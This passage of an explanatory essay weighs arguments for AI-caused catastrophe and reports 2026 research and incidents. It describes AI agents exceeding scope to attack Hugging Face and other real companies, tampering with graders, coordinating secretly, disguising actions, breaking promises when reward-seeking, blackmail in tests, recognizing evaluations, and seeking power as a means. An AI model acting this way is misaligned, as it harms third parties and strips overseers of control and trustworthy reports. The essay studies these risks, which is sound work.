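5. It is able to prevail over the people who try to stop it.

"Aim" means only that the system steers reliably towards some outcome and finds another route if the first is blocked. A chess program has an aim in this sense without caring about chess. If all five premises hold, people lose control permanently. What happens to them afterwards depends on the system's aim, and extinction is the worst possible outcome but not the only one.

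### Near-certain death or a reducible risk

Yudkowsky and Soares think premises 2 to 5 are all close to certain once someone builds superintelligence with present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet humans now make sweeteners with almost no energy. They expect AI training to produce aims just as loosely connected to what it rewarded. Few such aims would require living people, and nearly all would be easier to achieve with the matter and energy that people depend on, so the AI could kill people without hating them. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe the first failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

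This version requires a lot of certainty about each premise. If each of the four premises is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, all four together are only 66 per cent likely. For all four together to be 96 per cent likely, each has to be about 99 per cent likely.

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, makes a much weaker claim. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argues that nobody knows how to ensure that a system smarter than people will behave as its developers intend. Because so much is at stake, he thinks people should demand very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. This argument puts the burden of proof on sceptics. It is much harder to refute than a prediction of catastrophe, but it gives little indication of how likely a catastrophe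 is.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* accepts the danger but rejects the claim that training inevitably makes models seek power. In his experience, models are stranger and more complicated than single-minded goal-seekers, and they take on characters learned from human writing. Those characters could still be dangerous if, for example, a model imitated the rebellious AIs of science fiction or followed a moral principle to a monstrous conclusion. He thinks developers can reduce the risk by training models on explicit principles, studying their inner workings and monitoring their behavior, with some help from legislation. His company sells models developed in roughly this way, so he has a financial interest in this view.

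| Premise | Yudkowsky and Soares | Bengio | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Much more capable systems | Coming, unless governments stop it | Nobody can rule it out, even soon | Possible by 2027 |
| 2. Aims nobody chose | Almost certain with present methods | A plausible side effect of training | Possible, often as an odd personality |
| 3. No correction in time | There is no second try | No known method, but research may find one | Developers can catch many problems |
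| 4. Seeking power | Follows from almost any aim | Follows from a goal of self-preservation | One possibility among several |
| 5. Able to prevail | Almost certain | Too likely to gamble on | A serious possibility |

Disputes of this kind are seldom about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, which are questions about premises 1 and 3.

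### How fast and how far AI will improve

Bengio argues that an AI would be dangerous if it matched the best people at AI research, even if it lacked some other human abilities. Once a company had trained such a system, the company could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break. He thinks recursive self-improvement might then take AI from human level to superintelligence in months.

Sceptics doubt that this process would keep accelerating. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips, electricity and time. If AI made 90 per cent of the work instantaneous but the other 10 per cent took as long as before, research as a whole would be only ten times faster, however clever the AI was. Later discoveries may also be harder to make than earlier ones.

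This is a good objection to an explosion without limit, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Premise 1 doesn't depend on a runaway process, because steady progress would eventually produce much more capable systems too. Slower progress mainly weakens premise 3, since it gives people longer to notice problems and fix them.

The best-known case that AI will spread slowly is the April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing a method from building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. They argue that adoption takes decades because laws, habits and workplaces change slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people.

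But a loss of control could happen before hospitals and law firms have reorganised to use AI. AI companies are the first users of their own models, and Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026. An escape could begin inside one of these companies, with a system that hardly anyone outside had adopted.

In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" did not mean unimportant. Two months later they published a list of common ground with Kokotajlo and some of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, and that strong general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore mostly a forecast that such systems are not close, and it is much less reassuring to someone who thinks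 they are.

### Where unwanted aims could come from

In reinforcement learning, a model that works out what the grader rewards can score as well as one that pursues what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked for an odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

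To test whether a model follows its developers or seeks reward, the researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. They changed the model's beliefs through training because a capable model that is simply told what the grader wants may treat the statement as a possible trap. The first copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second should be more honest if it seeks reward.

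They did this with saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run without safety training. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
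| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest only when it believed that honesty would score well. In 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also sided increasingly with the grader as training went on. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

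This is probably the best direct evidence for premise 2, but it comes from versions that had not gone through safety training, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One course project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

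Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments. Guessing what the grader will reward works almost everywhere, unlike a trick that only solves one type of puzzle. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough.

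The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula of the same general kind for one common training method. Each batch of training changes a behaviour's weight (on a logarithmic scale) by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, Ā is its average scoring advantage, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With the same advantage, a behaviour found in 10 per cent of attempts gains ten times as much per batch as one found in 1 per cent. An unwanted habit can therefore grow slowly for a while and then take off. The report's authors predicted changes during training more accurately when they used both the starting share and the advantage. If developers can forecast which bad habits will spread, they can also intervene earlier, so this work weakens premise 3 even as it supports premise 2.

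A common objection to premise 2 is that models learn from human writing and so pick up human values along with human knowledge. This objection has some merit. OpenAI found that rewarding good traits, such as truthfulness, in realistic scenarios also improves behaviour in areas the training did not cover. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the core results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. Samyani and Jozdien attribute the weaker results mainly to their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

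But human writing also contains plenty of lying and cruelty, and a model can describe a value perfectly without acting on it. Developers have trouble choosing which parts it absorbs. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a partly trained version of Google's Gemini that had learned from a "teacher" model's answers and had picked up a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test. Deleting some small sets of prompts from the training data did not remove the tendency, but replacing the teacher's answers to those prompts with another model's did. Bad habits evidently pass from one model to the next in ways that researchers can't yet trace. Good habits can pass on too, so the objection makes premise 2 less certain without refuting it.

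### Whether anyone would notice in time

The latest models look better behaved. After the summer's Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports a similar fall in how often the models falsified data labels, from 36 per cent to 0.17 per cent.

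Either the developers fixed the problem or the newer model got better at recognising tests. In 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples, GPT-6 Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. A reward-seeking model would get the same good scores.

This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control. They think people will not give an AI system serious power until it has proved reliable in less important work, and that a system which badly misread its instructions would fail long before then. That argument works well for an AI that misreads its instructions, but a reward-seeker would do well in a trial period precisely because somebody was checking. Their other proposals, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs,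 are more robust because they don't assume that the model's aims are good.

AI may also help correct such faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, also worked on larger models, and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is evidence against the idea that correction must always lag behind capability. But public tests can already measure these faults, and premise 3 is mainly about faults that no test has found.

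### Why a system would seek power

An agent whose job is to keep a website online has a reason to stop anyone from switching off the computer it runs on, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't do the job if it isn't running. Money, computing power and access to other systems also help an agent do its job, whatever that job is. More simply, Bengio adds, somebody could deliberately give an AI the goal of self-preservation.

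Instructions not to cause harm would help, but he doubts they would be enough. Suppose an AI has a goal and a set of safety rules written in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to achieve under every reasonable reading of the rules, there is no problem. If it is difficult, the AI searches for a reading that allows the goal, much as a company's lawyers search for loopholes in the tax code. Legislators can close a loophole after someone has used it, but people might not get many such chances with a superintelligence. They also couldn't count on bargaining with it, because a deal is stable only when neither side is confident of defeating the other.

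Showing that power would be useful to an AI system falls far short of showing that the system will seize it. Most people could use more money, but very few rob banks. An AI's aims can also be modest. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended motives, especially reward-seeking, may take little to satisfy. Developers could give such an AI what it wants as long as they do not catch it acting dangerously, so it would have less to gain from disempowering them. This approach seems promising for an AI that wants a high score today, but less so for one with plans for the next century.

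Current models appear closer to the modest kind. Bronson Schoen of Apollo, one of Højmark's co-authors, doubts that recent incidents come from models with coherent long-term schemes, according to The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. But he warns that a model with a lasting aim could behave exactly like one that is merely cheating on a test, and companies are now training models on much longer tasks. Premise 4 has the least direct evidence.

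### Whether it could win

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the model's cyber safeguards were off. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, in a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges but none of the harder "Elite" ones.

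Hacking is a useful first step for an AI to get money or computing power, and models are quickly getting better at it. But defeating everyone would be much harder than breaking into one company. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people who worry about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which also depends on resources, permissions and physical control. LeCun expects defenders to have AI as well. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he predicted that breakthroughs would spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would keep a decisive lead. He also predicted that personal AI assistants would filter out manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail.

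Bengio replies that the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defence. A spam filter can miss a few messages without much harm, but an attacker could prepare a biological weapon secretly and release it everywhere at once. The defenders would then have to find a cure while people were dying. Human attackers usually hold back because the disease could kill them too, but an AI would not have that reason to hold back.

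Critics often complain that nobody specifies how an AI running on a computer would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it, and that anyone who could predict the moves would play as well as the grandmaster. They also tell a story in which an escaped AI gets money and human helpers, but they don't rely on its details.

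The chess comparison is helpful, but it leaves out the starting position. Even a grandmaster loses to a beginner if she has only a king and a pawn. A confident prediction therefore depends on what the AI starts with, and at first it would need people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to do this work would soon stop running. The danger remains, because the AI could wait or persuade people to build the robots, but those extra steps would give people chances to notice and respond. The lack of a detailed path to extinction is a strong objection to claims that it is nearly certain, but a much weaker one to Bengio, who claims only that nobody has ruled such paths out. Catastrophes short of extinction also need fewer steps, and Amodei gives a fairly specific example in which a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet.

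### Misuse needs no misaligned AI

Misuse doesn't depend on premises 2 to 4, because a person supplies the aim. Somebody has to want to cause mass death, get help from an AI that provides the missing skill, carry out the physical work and overcome society's defences. Ability and motive have rarely gone together, and Amodei's main worry is that AI could change this. A person with the training to make a dangerous virus usually has a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner usually lacks the training, which AI could give him. Governments and companies can misuse AI as well. Bengio points out that even perfect control over a superintelligence would leave open who controls it, and whether they would use it to dominate everyone else.

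The best public test of whether AI gives beginners laboratory skills had a mostly reassuring result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

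Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts had predicted 27 per cent and skilled forecasters 12 per cent. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed particular DNA sequences.

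With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the other group) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to matter.

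The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which are now about a year and a half old. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case for newer models. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in 2025 did not give most beginners the skills of a virologist. It is much weaker evidence about current models, or about people who already have some training.

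Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence against biological attacks outside the model, because a model can't verify who is asking a laboratory question or why. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and health services can detect outbreaks sooner. These measures also work against attackers who use no AI, or who use an open model with its safeguards removed. They don't help much if attackers improve faster than laboratories and governments can respond.

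### Multiplying the steps

It is tempting to give each premise a probability and multiply. Suppose someone thinks that premise 1 has an 80 per cent chance, premise 2 has 60, premises 3 and 4 have 50 each and premise 5 has 40. The product is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.048,

or about 5 per cent. These numbers are purely illustrative. The exercise is useful because it shows that someone can find every premise fairly plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. It also shows where disagreement matters, since raising premise 5 from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the result.

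The multiplication is valid only if each number is the probability of that premise *given that all the earlier ones are true*. People tend to judge each premise separately, and this can go badly wrong when the premises have a common cause. Suppose premise 1 is true and there are two equally likely possibilities. Either alignment is hard, and each of the other four premises has a 90 per cent chance, or it is easy, and each has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who considers any one premise alone will correctly say 50 per cent. Multiplying four of these gives 6 per cent. The right answer is

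½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33,

which is more than five times as high. The first failure is a sign that alignment is hard, which makes the next failure more likely. Once premise 2 has come true in this example, the chance of premise 3 is 82 per cent, no longer 50.

Dependence can also lower the estimate. If an AI with an unwanted aim makes an early and obvious mistake, people may become much more careful, which would make premise 3 less likely than it seemed beforehand. A sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into 20 stages and giving each a 70 per cent chance, for a combined chance of less than 0.1 per cent, and an advocate can make it look more probable by leaving stages out. A single chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. If misuse separately had a 3 per cent chance of causing one, the combined risk in the first example would be nearly 8 per cent.

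## What recent incidents with AI agents show

Most of the evidence for these premises so far comes from tests that researchers set up. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real companies while the people running the agents thought they had cut them off from the outside world. Nobody was hurt, and people disagree about whether the break-ins were early signs of a loss of control or fairly ordinary security failures.

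### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent got a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it left off the usual cyber safeguards. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

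The most detailed account of what they did instead is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

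Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended weakness doesn't lead to the flag in 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. So they tried to deceive or tamper with the grader, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*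 (2026) confirms that the campaign did not improve their scores.

METR found that the agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that the agent should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90 per cent joined in. A few refused. Others vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access, arguing that this would manipulate a real person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

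Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something. One still had a very large budget left when its peers urged it to end its run for an experiment. It hesitated, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." There may be an ordinary explanation for this eerie-looking behavior. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes the habit of teamwork spread to agents that were supposed to work alone.

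### Detection, damage and what remains unknown

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring, which uses AI to pick out suspicious events, detected the intrusion. The company locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and staff connected the two events the next day. By then the agents had spent almost a week attacking OpenAI's own network and had gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

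OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Their repairs happened to wipe it, the tests resumed, and agents rebuilt it almost immediately. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought but was not running them on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

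The attack had mostly died down before anyone stopped it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why.

The damage was small for such a large intrusion. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the well-known security expert Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, though it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. OpenAI (2026) added in a 28 July update to its first statement that the agents had used four accounts on other online services. Schneier still asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI, and he compared the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped and disabled many of the computers on the early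 internet.

METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, so it did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions the agents had disguised. All the examples METR found were obvious small trials, but it could have missed better-disguised ones. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

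### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

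One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. The third broke into one company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

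Anthropic first called these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it met was simulated. It later withdrew this judgement, admitting in a more thorough assessment that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Researchers reran the models from particular points in the transcripts, changing the evidence that the target was real. Mythos 5 continued even when this evidence was stronger, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. The third model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January.

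The assessment describes two faults: recklessness, and biased reasoning in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. But CNN's Liu and Gold report that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. By contrast, the Hugging Face agents had rejected a much milder approach to a stranger.

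In October Anthropic disclosed some unintended actions that did not involve hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Anderson (2026) also mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before that step.

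According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tip is weak evidence of hidden aims, since the task practically encouraged the model to fill in forms. It is more worrying that Anthropic took so long to find and report the incident when it was already searching for such cases.

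### How often agents misbehave

Anecdotes can't show how common this behaviour is. Gray Swan, a security start-up, tried to measure part of it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026. It put AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which they cheated. Rates ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent, depending on the model. Google made both the model with the highest rate and one that cheated in only 8 per cent of runs, so differences in how careful companies are can't fully explain the results.

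Even a small rate produces many cases when people use a model often enough. But ordinary work probably offers fewer temptations than a test of cheating. The last column of the table is based on the illustrative assumption that one ordinary task in 1,000 is as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cases in a million runs like the test | Cases in a million ordinary runs |
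|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41,000 | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 | 80 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 | 509 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 | 628 |

Most of these cases would be trivial, such as a program that passes its tests without doing its job. Serious cases are much rarer. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or roughly 43 per million. But rare faults still matter at this scale. A fault that occurs on average once in a million independent runs has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a million runs.

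One of the Hugging Face agents found the working credentials and posted them, and hundreds of others built on that discovery, so the agents were not acting independently. When agents can communicate, the chance that one of them starts a behaviour may be tiny while the chance that the rest join in is over 90 per cent. A cheating rate measured in separate runs does not include this influence between agents.

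### Ordinary failure or early warning

Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, but he worries that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe. He wrote in September 2026 that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months (about March to September 2027), by which he meant creating a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get".

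Sceptics see a failure to keep dangerous tests properly isolated. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. He writes for Sophos, which sells security products, but his argument fits the Anthropic cases, where the models needed only weak passwords and other simple openings to get in. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", and wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

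If the sceptics are right, incidents should become rarer once companies isolate their tests and turn on their monitors, even as models improve. Most of the remaining incidents should come from tests of hacking ability run with the safeguards off. If Amodei is right, more capable models should get around the new defences, behave similarly in other kinds of work, and cause more damage.

Some of the evidence favours the sceptics. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Gray Swan's low scores also suggest that developers can train models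 to cheat less, although models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

Other facts are harder to explain as poor security. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. They then attacked a company that many of them recognised as off limits. The flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the probing. This fits the research on reward-seeking and suggests that better isolation would hide the tendency without removing it.

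The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in these incidents suggests a long-term plan. But METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, and 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or infrastructure. This is a modest, short-lived example of agents seeking power as a means to another goal. Until then, there was very little evidence of this behavior outside artificial tests.

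Amodei's argument about the models' behaviour is therefore the stronger one, but his timetable is much less well supported. In July the agents misunderstood their grader, overwrote one another's work and sometimes crashed their own runs. To keep control of the internet, a swarm would have to survive while governments and companies everywhere tried to remove it, often with their own AI. More capable agents would presumably make fewer mistakes, but nobody has shown that they will be good enough by September 2027.

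Defenders may also have trouble using AI. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers.

A quiet 2027 wouldn't necessarily prove Amodei wrong, because his warning might have led companies to slow down or improve their defences. A better test would be whether serious incidents keep falling when much more capable agents do long tasks with the new safeguards in place. If they do, and outsiders can check the figures, the sceptics' case will be considerably stronger.

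### Learning from near misses

This was a real breach for Hugging Face, but at most a near miss for everyone else. A crash in 1974 showed the aviation industry why airlines should share what they learn from near misses. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the American authorities set up a system that lets crews report errors confidentially, with some protection from punishment, so that every airline can learn from them.

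The nuclear industry has a case even closer to Amodei's argument. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at 9 per cent of full power, and they corrected the error without serious damage. Eighteen months later much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor at 97 per cent power, and part of the core melted. A mistake that is harmless at low power can therefore be ruinous at high power. Nuclear engineers could calculate what the fault would do at full power, but nobody can calculate what a mistake would do in a more capable swarm of AI agents.

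Investigators of a near miss ask which defences failed and which held. At OpenAI, training did not restrain most of the agents, isolation failed, the monitors were off, and the warning from May didn't reach the right people. Hugging Face's detection worked, but only after the agents were inside. The sudden end of so many runs on 12 July helped a great deal, but it may have been a coincidence, so nobody can rely on it as a defence next time.

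Air-crash investigators in the United States also have legal powers that METR lacks. OpenAI chose the dates METR would study and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says it indicated any important omissions. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected how it drafted the report, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR would want for a full inquiry, including the ability to run the models itself, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

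Selective reporting makes the incidents hard to count. Strange stories spread most widely, and a company that searches its records for incidents will look worse than one that doesn't. Several disclosures followed OpenAI's announcement in July, at least partly because people had started looking. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly says in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

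First reports can also greatly understate what happened. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had believed only one or two agents were responsible. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and most of the victims hadn't raised the alarm themselves. But when Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. That is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's past tests, but it isn't evidence about companies that haven't looked.

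The absence of a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose that three years ago someone thought it equally likely that AI had a 10 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 73 per cent at the higher risk and 99.7 per cent at the lower one. After three such years, the person should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 per cent to 42 per cent. Thirty such years would lower it to about 4 per cent.

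Even this calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. Airlines can learn from decades of flights because new aircraft resemble old ones, but the quiet years with AI involved much weaker models. The jump in hacking ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows this difference.

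## How likely experts think a catastrophe is, and how far to trust them

Because the record is so short, most people have to rely on what experts believe, and the experts disagree widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) figures ranging from less than 0.01 per cent for LeCun to 99.9 per cent for Yampolskiy. It puts Bengio at 20 per cent, Hinton at 10 to 20, Amodei at 10 to 25, and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, at 46.

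### What a p(doom) figure is

A p(doom) is a degree of belief. Someone who says 5 per cent would be about as surprised by a catastrophe as by drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty. The belief may be well informed, but nobody can check it against a track record, because the catastrophe has never happened and, if it is extinction, can happen only once. By contrast, if a weather forecaster often gives a 5 per cent chance of rain, anyone can look up those days and check whether it rained on about one in twenty of them.

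Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes Hinton telling CNN in August that anyone who estimates the probability of catastrophe "is really just making a wild guess". Scribner also gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99 per cent, not 99.9, which lowers humanity's implied chance of survival from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two chances, so both figures are probably best read as a way of sounding very sure.

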